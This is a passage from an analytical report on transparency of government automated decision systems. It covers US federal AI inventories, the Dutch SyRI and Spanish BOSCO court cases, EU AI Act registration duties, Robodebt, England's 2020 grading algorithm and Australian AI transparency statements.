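Forty-four uses, about one in six, left the top category. Of these, 28 went straight to "not high-impact", and agencies gave no reason for 18 of them, including all those from the Department of Veterans Affairs. The inventory therefore required the least information about the biggest changes in classification.

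*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, supports these figures. It matched entries only by agency and name and found fewer pairs, but almost the same share of uses in the top category, 85%, stayed there. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine Justice Department law enforcement uses, and upgraded eight others.

The written reasons were not always informative. Across the 2025 inventory, agencies explained 109 decisions that a presumed high-impact use was not high-impact, but they used only 69 different texts. All 32 of the Justice Department's explanations repeated the same sentence, which restates the official definition. One of them was for LexisNexis Accurint, whose output the department described identically in 2024 and 2025. Under the system's 2024 label, the department had to answer a question about an impact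 assessment. It left the answer blank that year, and the question no longer applied in 2025.

PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, has been linked to decisions on early release. Within the Justice Department, the Office of Justice Programs labelled it high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not.

Some downgrades are probably right. For instance, the Energy Department removed the label from two general-purpose Copilot tools at a national laboratory, which do not seem to have needed it. But when an agency gives no reason for a downgrade, readers cannot tell whether it is a corrected mistake or an evasion.

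Agencies mostly defend their downgrades by saying that the AI's output is not a principal basis for any decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to judge when a human uses software to inform a decision, and that it would be clearer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. The "principal basis" wording cannot explain all the downgrades, since Langevin finds it in the 2024 definition too, but it makes them easy to justify because almost every score or match goes through an official.

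Uses that kept the high-impact label often had incomplete entries too. Brookings calculated that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required information about risk, counting answers such as "in progress" as missing. Das and colleagues found that only 18% reported established training for operators. They also found that 45% did not describe the system's potential impacts, and nearly all of those entries came from Veterans Affairs.

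### When a new answer replaces an old one

Each inventory replaces the last, with no record of what changed. In both years, agencies had to say whether 485 matched uses involved personally identifiable information. In 2025, agencies added an answer for 102 of these uses and dropped one for 90. The Justice Department accounted for 100 of the additions and Veterans Affairs for 76 of the losses, so whether the public learned more or less depended mainly on the department.

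The entry for the Care Assessment Needs Score, which Veterans Affairs calculates from patients' health records, was one of those that lost information. In 2024 the department listed the data used to calculate it, including medical conditions, laboratory results, medication and social history. It named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as features of the model. It also said that the system involved no personally identifiable information, even though the score draws on individual patients' records.

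A statistician reading that entry might have asked whether the score was equally accurate for Black and white veterans, and a privacy lawyer might have questioned the claim about personal information. In 2025 the department left all three answers blank. Nothing indicates that it had changed the score or stopped using race, but someone who read only the 2025 inventory would not know to raise these questions.

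Homeland Security's entry for Hurricane Score changed in a different way. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used this tool on people it allowed to live in the community during their immigration cases, rating from one to five how likely each person was to abscond. The department acknowledged that a wrong score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements.

In 2024 the department named false positives and bias as risks and said people could contest an outcome through an established process. In 2025 it mentioned only false positives, described the score as one of many factors, and said the law barred appeals. It also dropped country of origin from the list of demographic features. That could reflect an important improvement to the model or just a shorter description of the same one, and the entry does not show which.

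Das and colleagues recommend permanent public identifiers, a log of changes, a reason for every reclassification, and separate codes for different kinds of missing answers. Such codes would have helped their own study, which used OMB's combined file as it stood in April 2026 and counted as blank some answers that agencies supplied late.

### What followed from the entries

FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, examines the inventories agency by agency, and researchers at Brookings and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, comment on what is missing. When Homeland Security published its 2025 inventory in January 2026, FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) drew attention to Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to check people's faces and fingerprints against government records.

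The news site 404 Media had already revealed the app, and Democratic lawmakers were already seeking limits on its misuse. The inventory gave these critics official evidence that officers had been using the app since May 2025, and that ICE had not finished an impact assessment, identified the app's potential impacts or set up an appeal process. The Toxics Release Inventory similarly helped officials who already wanted stricter controls. Officers were still using the app in April despite the disclosure. Neither FedScoop's coverage nor the two studies mention a lawsuit or congressional inquiry that began with an inventory entry.

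The deadline of 3 April had more visible effects. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet it and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine risk fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It had also moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them, which made them exempt. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the requirements. Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had published no update.

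Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the update with the January version. Most high-impact entries now had answers about risk. But the border agency had removed the high-impact label from an identity-checking app for travellers and deleted the app's risk information, without explanation. ICE had changed the status of a licence plate reader from deployed back to pilot and deleted its risk answers too. The update also showed that ICE had used a high-impact translation tool in immigration interviews for a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed.

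The same update listed four uses as retired. One was an ICE tool that had used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants since January. NBC News had reported that an error in an AI screening tool sent ICE recruits to offices without proper training, though FedScoop could not establish whether it was the same tool. Another was Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since February 2019.

These retirements are the closest the federal inventories have come to showing the fifth step of the pressure argument, in which an agency changes or drops a system. Both ICE tools were high-impact, so the April deadline may have forced the agency to either complete the safeguards or drop the tools. Bad publicity may also have contributed, especially for the hiring tool. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, guessed that Hurricane Score had not helped ICE as intended. The department gave no reason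 in the inventory and did not respond to FedScoop's questions before publication.

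## European law: two court rulings and the AI Act's public database

The White House memorandum behind the US inventories gives the public no enforceable rights. In Europe, campaigners have won court rulings against governments over automated systems. In 2020 Dutch campaigners persuaded a court to strike down the law behind SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, though the government never revealed how the system worked. In 2025 a Spanish foundation won access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for cheaper electricity. The EU's AI Act also requires public bodies to register some of their systems in a public database, but nobody can look them up yet.

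### What SyRI linked

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, let Dutch agencies combine their records to find people who might be breaking the rules on benefits, taxes or work. Two or more bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, would ask the social affairs minister to run a project in a particular area. The law allowed projects to use 17 categories of data. *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), from The Hague District Court, lists them all, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education grants, pensions, debts, benefits and whether a person has health insurance. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, found it hard to think of any personal data the list left out.

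A project had four main stages:

1. A processing agency combined the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
2. Software compared the coded records with a risk model. Each warning sign earned points, with more for rarer signs, and a total below a set threshold did not count as a potential hit.
3. The agency decoded the hits and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who chose the cases that deserved investigation.
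4. The minister sent a "risk report" on each of these people or companies to the bodies that had asked for the project. Police and prosecutors could request the reports too.

The government gave only a few examples of warning signs, such as a bank balance that had risen sharply within a year, or several rented garages combined with several newly registered vehicles. Even a full list would not have shown whom the model selected. For example, if the garages earned three points and the vehicles four, a threshold of six would flag only people with both, while a threshold of two would flag people with either.

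The government could keep a risk report on a person on file for two years without having to tell them. It announced each project in the official gazette, and people could ask whether there was a report on them, but they first had to suspect that there might be one. The government had launched five projects since 2015, and it confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts".

### What the state refused to reveal

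The lawsuit began in March 2018. The claimants included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two privacy and civil rights groups, an association that defends the privacy of psychotherapy patients, a national council of benefit recipients and two well-known writers. The trade union federation FNV joined them, and the UN's expert on extreme poverty, Philip Alston, supported their case. The court admitted the other organisations' claims but not those of the writers or the benefit recipients' council.

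The state would not disclose the risk model, its warning signs or the data used in any particular project, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour if they knew. It told the court that SyRI was harmless, a "simple decision tree" that compared existing records to find discrepancies and did not learn from data or predict offences. The claimants believed that it used deep learning and data mining.

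The Hague District Court could not tell who was right because the state had not given even the judges information they could verify. The judges accepted for the purposes of the case that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, but pointed out that the law would have allowed it.

### How secrecy counted against the state

The court judged the law under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life for a legitimate purpose only if the interference is necessary and strikes a fair balance between the public interest and the people affected. The judges agreed that fighting fraud was important enough. The state estimated welfare fraud at €500 million to €1 billion, and the claimants did not contest the figures. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls this part of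 the ruling somewhat disappointing. The outcome therefore depended on whether the law protected people well enough.

Secrecy made it hard for the state to show that it did. People could not contest a risk report without knowing how the model had produced it, and those it did not flag could not check that the government had used their data properly. The judges also saw a risk that SyRI would make biased connections, for example to low income or a migration background, and said that nobody could assess from the law whether the safeguards addressed that risk. The inspectorate's analysts removed false hits by hand, but how they made the final selection was also secret.

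The law did not provide an independent check, which might have made up for some of this. Each agency judged for itself whether its data were necessary. A national steering group gave the minister only non-binding advice, and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The state had carried out a data protection assessment for the law as a whole but not for the individual projects, and the judges found its explanation for this inadequate.

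On 5 February 2020 the court held that the SyRI rules were "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and had no binding effect. In a statement Scoop published as *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), Alston said this was one of the first times a court anywhere had stopped a welfare authority from using digital technology in this way.

The court objected only to keeping risk models secret "without further legal safeguards to compensate", which seems to leave room for a secret model that an independent body examines in advance. It also refused to order the state to release the models used in two projects. It said the claimants could seek disclosure through a separate procedure in the administrative courts, and that the state did not have to publish a model just because the law behind it was unlawful.

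SyRI therefore does not fit the five steps of the pressure argument. The agency disclosed almost nothing, so no reader could find a fault in the model, yet a court still took away the government's legal basis for the system. The claimants won because the state's secrecy was itself a fault in the law. But they did not learn whether SyRI had singled out migrants or poor people. That information would have helped anyone examining a similar system.

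### BOSCO and the electricity discount

Spanish households in financial difficulty can get a discount on their electricity bills. Electricity companies send applications to the ecological transition ministry's program, BOSCO, which checks them against official records. According to *Comentario de la Sentencia del Tribunal Supremo 1119/2025*, a legal commentary, the program determines whether an applicant is a "vulnerable" or "severely vulnerable" consumer.

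The rules for the discount are public, so an outsider can compare BOSCO's results with the law. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found that the program was rejecting people who qualified, including some widowed pensioners and large families. Configuration errors affected thousands of vulnerable people.

In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical documents and source code. Spain's transparency council told the ministry to release the specification and test results but allowed it to withhold the code. Civio sued, lost in 2021 and again on appeal in 2024. The Supreme Court agreed in November 2024 to decide whether the ministry should release the code, as Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) reports.

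Civio had found errors without the code, but the code could still reveal errors that the specification would not, because a specification only describes what a program is supposed to do. If all state pensions count under the specification, but a programmer has entered only the category number for retirement pensions, the document will look correct while the program rejects widows.

The state relied on copyright and security. Copyright was a weak defence for software that the ministry did not sell. Security was a more serious concern because the program connects to records on people's income and families, which an attacker might reach through a weakness in the code.

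Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, nevertheless ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025. In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the judges weighed the exceptions in Spain's transparency law against the public's interest in access, and decided that the ministry had to provide the code. They reasoned that outside scrutiny can make software safer, because it gives an agency reason to build carefully and lets independent experts report weaknesses. They also held that people have a constitutional right of access to public information, which they can enforce against the administration. Wisner Glusko, in *The Impact of the Bosco Case*, calls the ruling a turning point.

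It is unclear whether the ministry has since handed over the code. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* presents the victory as an important precedent for access to the workings of public software. But the case was only about access. Even with the code, Civio would still have to find any remaining errors and persuade the ministry to correct them, and households that BOSCO wrongly refused would need a separate remedy.

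### What the AI Act asks of public bodies

Civio and the Dutch claimants had to fight for information that no law required the government to publish. The AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, creates a general disclosure duty for "high-risk" AI in listed areas such as education, employment, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops or sells a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A city that builds and uses its own software is both provider and deployer.

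Under Article 49 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, a public body must register itself and its use of a high-risk system in an EU database before using the system. The provider must register the system itself, and the public body may not use it until the provider has done so. The registration duty does not cover AI that helps run critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity networks.

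*Annex VIII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the text from before the 2026 amendment, lists the fields. The table gives the main fields and shows which still apply when a system is registered in the closed section.

| Who fills in the entry | Main fields in the public section | What remains in the closed section |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Name, purpose, brief description of the data and logic, status, countries of use, declaration of conformity, instructions for use | Name, purpose, status and countries of use |
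| Public body that uses it | Contact details, link to the provider's entry, summaries of the fundamental rights and data protection assessments | Contact details and link |

The instructions for use may be the most valuable part for a critical reader, because the AI Act requires them to include the accuracy found in testing. But these figures come from the provider, and the public body does not have to enter its own error rate or report how many people the system affects.

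The closed section covers law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can see it, according to the copy of the law at Springlex. Its entries also contain less information, so an inspector who looks up a border agency's risk score will find no description of its data or logic and will have to request the documents separately. An asylum applicant's lawyer can't see the entry at all. Agencies have good security reasons to hide how some police tools work, but the law keeps the whole entry from the public, including the tool's name and purpose, without requiring the agency to show that disclosure would do harm.

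### The impact assessment and the right to an explanation

Public bodies must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal note on the act. Companies must do the same before they use AI to judge creditworthiness or price insurance. Article 27 requires a public body to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system will affect, what specific harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The body must also send the results to the national authority that supervises AI.

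This is closer to Canada's questionnaire than to the AI Now Institute's proposal, although it produces no score. The body that wants the system writes the assessment, the public has no right to comment beforehand, and the database contains only a summary. A summary could easily omit an admission like that of the Dutch city, which said it had no error rate for its welfare software.

Article 86 gives people the right to demand a clear explanation when a public body bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. National or EU law can make exceptions.

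Fraud scores seem likely to cause disputes over what counts as a decision. An agency could argue that a flag only starts an investigation and that an official decides later. A critic could answer by citing the SyRI judgment, in which a Dutch district court found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even if no sanction followed. Other courts need not follow that ruling, because it came from a district court and concerned a different law.

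### Systems that the database may leave out

The duties apply only to software that meets the AI Act's definition of AI, which requires a system to infer how to produce its output. Peljto and colleagues report that the Commission's guidelines list linear and logistic regression, two common methods of calculating risk scores, as examples of software that is not AI. Peljto and colleagues also cite a concern that programs using fixed rules to decide eligibility could escape registration. In the guidelines, the Commission does count some rule-based expert systems as AI and acknowledges that no complete list is possible.

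BOSCO applies fixed legal rules, and the state described SyRI as a simple decision tree with points and a threshold. Both could therefore fall outside the database, although their effects on people were serious enough to lead to court cases. National registers can be broader. Peljto and colleagues cite a count of 34 registers in the EU, but many of these are voluntary.

Providers can also conclude that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human decision. They cannot do this if the system profiles people, which should keep most individual fraud scores in the high-risk category. Providers could more easily justify that conclusion for a tool that summarises case files.

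### What the 2026 amendment changed

Most of the rules for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the act and delaying these rules. The European Parliament approved an amended version by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. It attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisors.

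| Duty or right | Starting date after the amendment |
|---|---|
| Rules that define high-risk systems in the listed areas | 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Registration in the database | 2 August 2026, unchanged |
| Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, unchanged |
| Compliance for older systems in public bodies | 2 August 2030, unless redesigned significantly before then |

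The amendment postpones the sections of the act that define high-risk systems and set out most of the duties, but it does not postpone the later section on registration or the right to an explanation, which is in a different chapter. On a literal reading, a public body has had to register high-risk systems since August 2026, though the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not apply until 16 months later. A claimant who demanded an explanation today would face the same difficulty. The agency would probably reply that no system is legally high-risk yet, and that the transitional rules cover the software it already uses.

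The last row matters most for systems now in use. If a city launched a welfare score in 2025 and does not redesign it, the score can stay out of the database until August 2030.

The amendment also changed what providers must disclose when they declare that a system in a listed area is not high-risk. The Commission had proposed to drop registration for these systems. Lawmakers kept it, describing it in the amending text as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they deleted the fields for the countries where the system is available and for a short summary of the reasons for the exemption. Readers will still see which exemption a provider claims but not why it is supposed to apply. US agencies similarly removed the high-impact label from some systems without giving a reason. National authorities can request the provider's full assessment, so the change weakens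 public scrutiny more than official scrutiny.

Public bodies may now complete parts of their fundamental rights assessment by referring to the data protection assessment they have already written, so they don't have to describe the same risks twice. But the law does not require them to publish the data protection assessment, so readers might be unable to see the document cited.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents that the public cannot see. Under the amendment, they must request these documents through the national supervisor, which must respond without undue delay, but they keep any existing powers to ask an agency directly. These authorities could become the critical audience for the closed section if they have enough staff to read what they receive.

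### Whether the database is open

The European Commission's official text of *Article 71*, as amended, requires the Commission to build and run the database, most of which must be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, Euractiv, July 2026) reported that the Commission now planned to establish it in the second half of 2027.

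A test version of the AI Act's public database was online in August 2026. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* describes it as the official database, offering "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU". But the page is labelled "POC", which usually stands for proof of concept, and shows a welcome text with no entries. Public bodies' duty to register arguably began in August 2026, but they have no finished database to register in.

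### An enforceable right compared with a duty to publish

The two lawsuits relied on rights that someone outside the government could enforce, while the database relies on agencies to publish.

| | SyRI | BOSCO | The AI Act's database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 22 months from summons to judgment | About seven years from request to final ruling | Six years from the act's start to the deadline for older public systems |
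| Who does the work | Campaign groups and a trade union | One foundation | Every provider and public body with a covered system |
| Effect on the system | The government lost its legal basis | None ordered | None required |
| What the public gains | Little information about the model | A right to the source code | A short entry for each system outside the closed section |

Lawsuits are slow, but the AI Act has not been faster. The SyRI case took less than two years because the claimants could challenge a published law without first obtaining the model. Civio had to argue for access to the information itself, and its request went through a transparency council and three courts.

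The Dutch court ordered the state to pay €3,250.51 towards the winning side's costs, including €1,900.50 for lawyers at a standard rate. The real cost of almost two years of litigation was surely much higher. Few people who have lost a benefit could afford that, which helps explain why organisations brought both cases. A publication duty moves the cost to agencies and providers. They have to publish information about many systems that nobody will ever challenge, but outsiders can consult it for free.

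The main advantage of an enforceable right is that a minister can't lawfully ignore a court judgment, as they could ignore criticism based on a register entry. A good precedent also makes the next case easier, since another Spanish requester can now cite the BOSCO ruling instead of spending seven years establishing the same right. The AI Act provides for fines, but each member state decides how far they apply to its public bodies.

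Published entries could still make lawsuits easier. A lawyer could use the database to find which agencies have a particular system, read the summary of the assessment, and ask for an explanation on a client's behalf. This depends on the client knowing that AI played a part. The AI Act will require public bodies to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but that duty is among those postponed to December 2027. Until then, people affected by these decisions may not know to ask for an explanation.

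### Similar systems after the SyRI ruling

The Dutch court struck down only the rules for SyRI. It left in place a more general provision that lets agencies exchange data to fight fraud, and it said using risk profiles does not in itself violate the right to private life. Cities that ran their own systems under other laws could therefore continue, and anyone who objected would have to bring a new case.

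A year after the judgment, broadcasters found at least 25 Dutch municipalities that used algorithms to profile residents, according to NL Times' *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents*. Nissewaard, Brielle, Deventer and Goirle created risk profiles of people on welfare to help decide whose file to investigate, though Deventer's system was still an experiment. Other municipalities looked for signs of organised crime or tried to identify residents who needed help with debts. The count does not show that any of these systems was unlawful, and some may have had safeguards that SyRI lacked.

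Anton Ekker, the lawyer who won the SyRI case, told the broadcasters that there was "no clear picture of what municipalities are doing". A complete register would have provided that picture, but the voluntary national register had not yet opened. The ruling also did not stop Amsterdam from developing Smart Check, which the city dropped only after piloting it.

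## Robodebt and the 2020 exam grades: slow and fast responses to public pressure

SyRI's opponents won in court without learning how the system chose people to investigate. In two other disputes, an outsider could describe the method in a sentence, although no register exposed either system. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, estimated people's past earnings by spreading a year's income evenly over the year. It continued through almost three years of public protest. In England in 2020, a formula marked down many school leavers because of their schools' past results. The government abandoned it four days after pupils got their grades.

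### How averaging created false debts

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment falls as their earnings rise. From 2015 the human services department compared those reports with annual figures from the tax office. If the two disagreed and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the department divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights and recalculated each payment.

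Suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights, truthfully reports no income and receives $6,500. She earns $2,000 in each of the other 13 fortnights and claims nothing. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. Someone earning $1,000 a fortnight would be entitled to $50, so the department concludes that it overpaid her by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights she was unemployed. It bills her for $5,850, although she owes nothing.

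Averaging could also harm someone who claimed all year. Under the same rules, a man who earns nothing one fortnight and $1,400 the next is entitled to $500 for the first fortnight and nothing for the second. If the department treats him as earning $700 in each, it calculates that he was entitled to $200 each time, or $400 in total, and asks him to repay $100.

Income averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, analysed the government's data and found that almost no recipients had steady earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Whiteford explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed to errors because the Australian tax year does not match the academic year.

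Officials had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement. Robodebt made it routine and left people to disprove debts that could date back to 2010–11. The legal magazine LSJ explains that this was unlawful because the department could reclaim a payment only if it was satisfied that it had overpaid the person in that particular fortnight, which an annual figure cannot show.

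### Almost three years of protest

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the social services department advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law |
| July 2015 | The scheme starts as a pilot |
| Second half of 2016 | A new online system greatly increases the number of letters |
| January 2017 | Protest spreads and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opens an inquiry |
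| April 2017 | The Ombudsman recommends clearer letters and more help for recipients |
| June 2017 | A Senate committee recommends suspending the scheme |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm advises, in a draft, that averaging alone cannot establish a debt |
| November 2019 | The government stops relying on averaging alone, and the Federal Court declares one such debt invalid |
| May 2020 | The government promises refunds of about $720 million |
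| November 2020 | It settles a class action, adding $112 million in compensation |
| July 2023 | A royal commission publishes its report |

Ministers heard about the problem early. In *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt*, the independent MP Andrew Wilkie (2023) recalls warning them and the Ombudsman in 2016, after distressed constituents contacted him. Volunteers gathered hundreds of accounts online under the name #NotMyDebt, and Whiteford publicly criticised averaging in 2017. By the middle of that year, capable critics had found the scheme's central fault, but almost none of the people who objected could make the department stop.

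The Ombudsman could only make recommendations, and the 2017 report focused on how the department treated people rather than whether the debts were lawful. The department adopted many of the report's suggestions but kept averaging income. The government also rejected the Senate committee's call to suspend the scheme.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews officials' decisions, did have power over individual debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members repeatedly ruled against averaging. But each ruling settled one person's case, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level. The department did not appeal to the next level, where a ruling would have been public, so it could keep losing without most other recipients finding out.

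The government also kept the 2014 legal advice and the 2018 draft advice secret while the scheme was running, and the department never had the draft finalised. The advice was probably the most damaging secret, because critics already knew how averaging worked but did not know that the government's own lawyers doubted it was legal.

Two lawsuits eventually forced the government to act. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in early 2019, the department recalculated her debt to zero, which left a judge little to decide. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized, then brought a second case with Victoria Legal Aid. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, and about a week later it conceded that Amato's debt was invalid.

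By then the scheme had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another $475 million.

The royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to summon witnesses, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Albanese repeated those words as prime minister in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission found that officials had shown remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was lawful. According to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), it also criticised the Ombudsman's office and the information regulator, among other bodies.

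Many of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deal with the points where pressure had failed. The commission said departments should attach legal advice to budget proposals, and should either finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had not. It said the tribunal's successor should publish important first-level decisions on benefits, and department heads should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations. It also wanted to end the blanket secrecy of Cabinet documents, but the government refused.

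### How England calculated grades without exams

On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. For each subject, teachers predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. Teachers' predictions tend to be generous, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, built a model to keep results in line with earlier years.

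For A levels, the exams that decide most university places, the model started from the grades that a school's pupils had earned in the subject over the previous three years. It then adjusted for how well the current pupils had done in their GCSEs, the exams they took at 16:

share of a grade = past share + *m* × (expected share this year − expected share in past years)

The expected shares came from national data on how pupils with similar GCSE results usually did, and *m* was the proportion of current pupils whose GCSE results Ofqual could match.

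Suppose a school has 20 chemistry pupils, and 10% of its earlier pupils got an A. From national data, Ofqual would expect 20% of the current pupils to get an A, compared with 15% of the earlier ones. If every pupil has matched results, the forecast is 10 + (20 − 15) = 15%, or three As. If the teachers predicted six, the pupils they ranked fourth, fifth and sixth drop to a B, without any of their work being used in the model. Ofqual then moved the grade boundaries slightly to keep national results close to its forecast.

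A small group's past results are a poor guide to how its next pupils will do, because in a group of three each pupil makes up a third of the results. Ofqual therefore used only the teachers' grades for groups of about five or fewer, the model alone for groups above 15, and a mixture of the two for groups in between.

Relying on teachers' grades for small groups was statistically sensible but unfair in its effects. Teachers' grades were higher than the model's, so pupils in small groups did better, and private schools have more small groups. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools and by 2 points in state comprehensives. Overall, the model lowered about 39% of teachers' A level grades.

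### What Ofqual published, and when

Ofqual had said in the spring that it would use schools' past results, which was enough for critics to predict the main problem. Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a file of official emails, includes a warning from before results day that inequality would be "baked into the system" and that pupils at improving schools would lose out.

But outsiders could not test the model. The Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual two expert advisers, who declined to serve when Ofqual asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement that would have limited what they could say in public. In July a committee of MPs asked Ofqual to publish the model immediately. On 13 August, the day pupils received their A level results, Ofqual released the full method in a 319-page report, listed in FE News' *Awarding GCSE, AS & A levels in summer 2020* (2020).

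The 319-page report came too late for anyone to correct the model before it affected people, but it helped the protest by giving journalists official figures on private schools within hours. Disclosure made the argument more precise, though pupils could see without the report that their grades were lower than their teachers had predicted.

Results came out on Thursday 13 August. On Saturday Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, then withdrew them that evening. Pupils demonstrated outside the education department, and some prepared to sue. On Monday 17 August the government gave in. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that pupils received the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one. The same rule applied to GCSEs, so most younger pupils never had to accept the model's grades.

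### What made one government move faster

| | Robodebt | A level grades |
|---|---|---|
| When people were affected | One letter at a time, over more than four years | All on one morning |
| What they knew | That their income records supposedly did not match | That a formula had overridden their teachers |
| Who spoke for them | Volunteers, legal centres and some MPs | Families, schools, unions and MPs from the governing party |
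| How to reverse the decision | Admit unlawful debts and refund them | Use grades that schools had already submitted |
| From outcry to halt | About 34 months | Four days |

The timing of the harm may have mattered as much as its size. Pupils could compare results with their classmates on the day they received them and see a pattern. A person with a Robodebt letter had to decide alone whether the department was wrong, and the letter did not make clear that the figure came from averaging. Some people paid because they assumed they had made a mistake years before.

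Politicians had also taught the public to suspect benefit recipients. According to a summary released by DFAT, Australia's foreign affairs department, the commission's report says that welfare fraud was minuscule and urges politicians to abandon the story of "taxpayer versus welfare recipient". A minister could defend Robodebt as protecting public money, but it was much harder to defend taking a university place from an 18-year-old who had not been allowed to sit the exam.

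England could also reverse its decision more easily. Schools had already submitted an alternative grade for every pupil, and Scotland had switched to such grades six days earlier. University deadlines meant that ministers could not wait for a long inquiry. In Australia, the budget included expected savings from Robodebt, so stopping the scheme would have left a shortfall even before any refunds.

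Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, but the course of Robodebt suggests that sympathy and numbers are not essential. The victims were no more popular in November 2019 than in 2017, and the public already knew about averaging. The change was that the government now faced a court case it could not defend.

A fast response does not guarantee a good remedy either. The proportion of A and A* grades in England rose from about 25% in 2019 to 38% in 2020, which made results hard to compare across years and left some universities with too many students. The response did help many pupils whose grades the model had lowered. Ofqual's later study, *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, found the largest increases at schools with weaker past results, partly because their pupils had more room to improve.

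### Transparency statements in Australia

Australia's first general disclosure duty after the royal commission covered AI, but Robodebt had used simple division, not AI. Under a policy introduced in 2024, most federal departments and agencies had to publish an AI transparency statement by 28 February 2025. Each statement describes in general terms how an agency uses AI and what safeguards it has, whereas Britain's transparency records describe individual tools. A statement could comply with the policy without mentioning a scheme like Robodebt.

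Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) point out in *AI Transparency in Practice* that the policy sets no penalty for failing to publish and that courts are unlikely to enforce it. When they began their study in August 2025, they could not even find a list of the agencies that had to comply. They collected 110 statements, some of them voluntary, but found none for 30 bodies that the policy might cover. Nineteen statements mostly repeated the official standard. Fourteen did not address human oversight, and half of those came from agencies using AI.

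In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined 101 statements sentence by sentence. The median length was 498 words, and a typical statement required a college reading level. All the statements discussed compliance with rules, usually at some length, but only 41% defined AI. The researchers also used a language model to score the writing against four parts of the government's plain-language guide, and the average was 1.55 out of 4. They checked only ten scores by hand, so the findings on reading level and content are firmer evidence.

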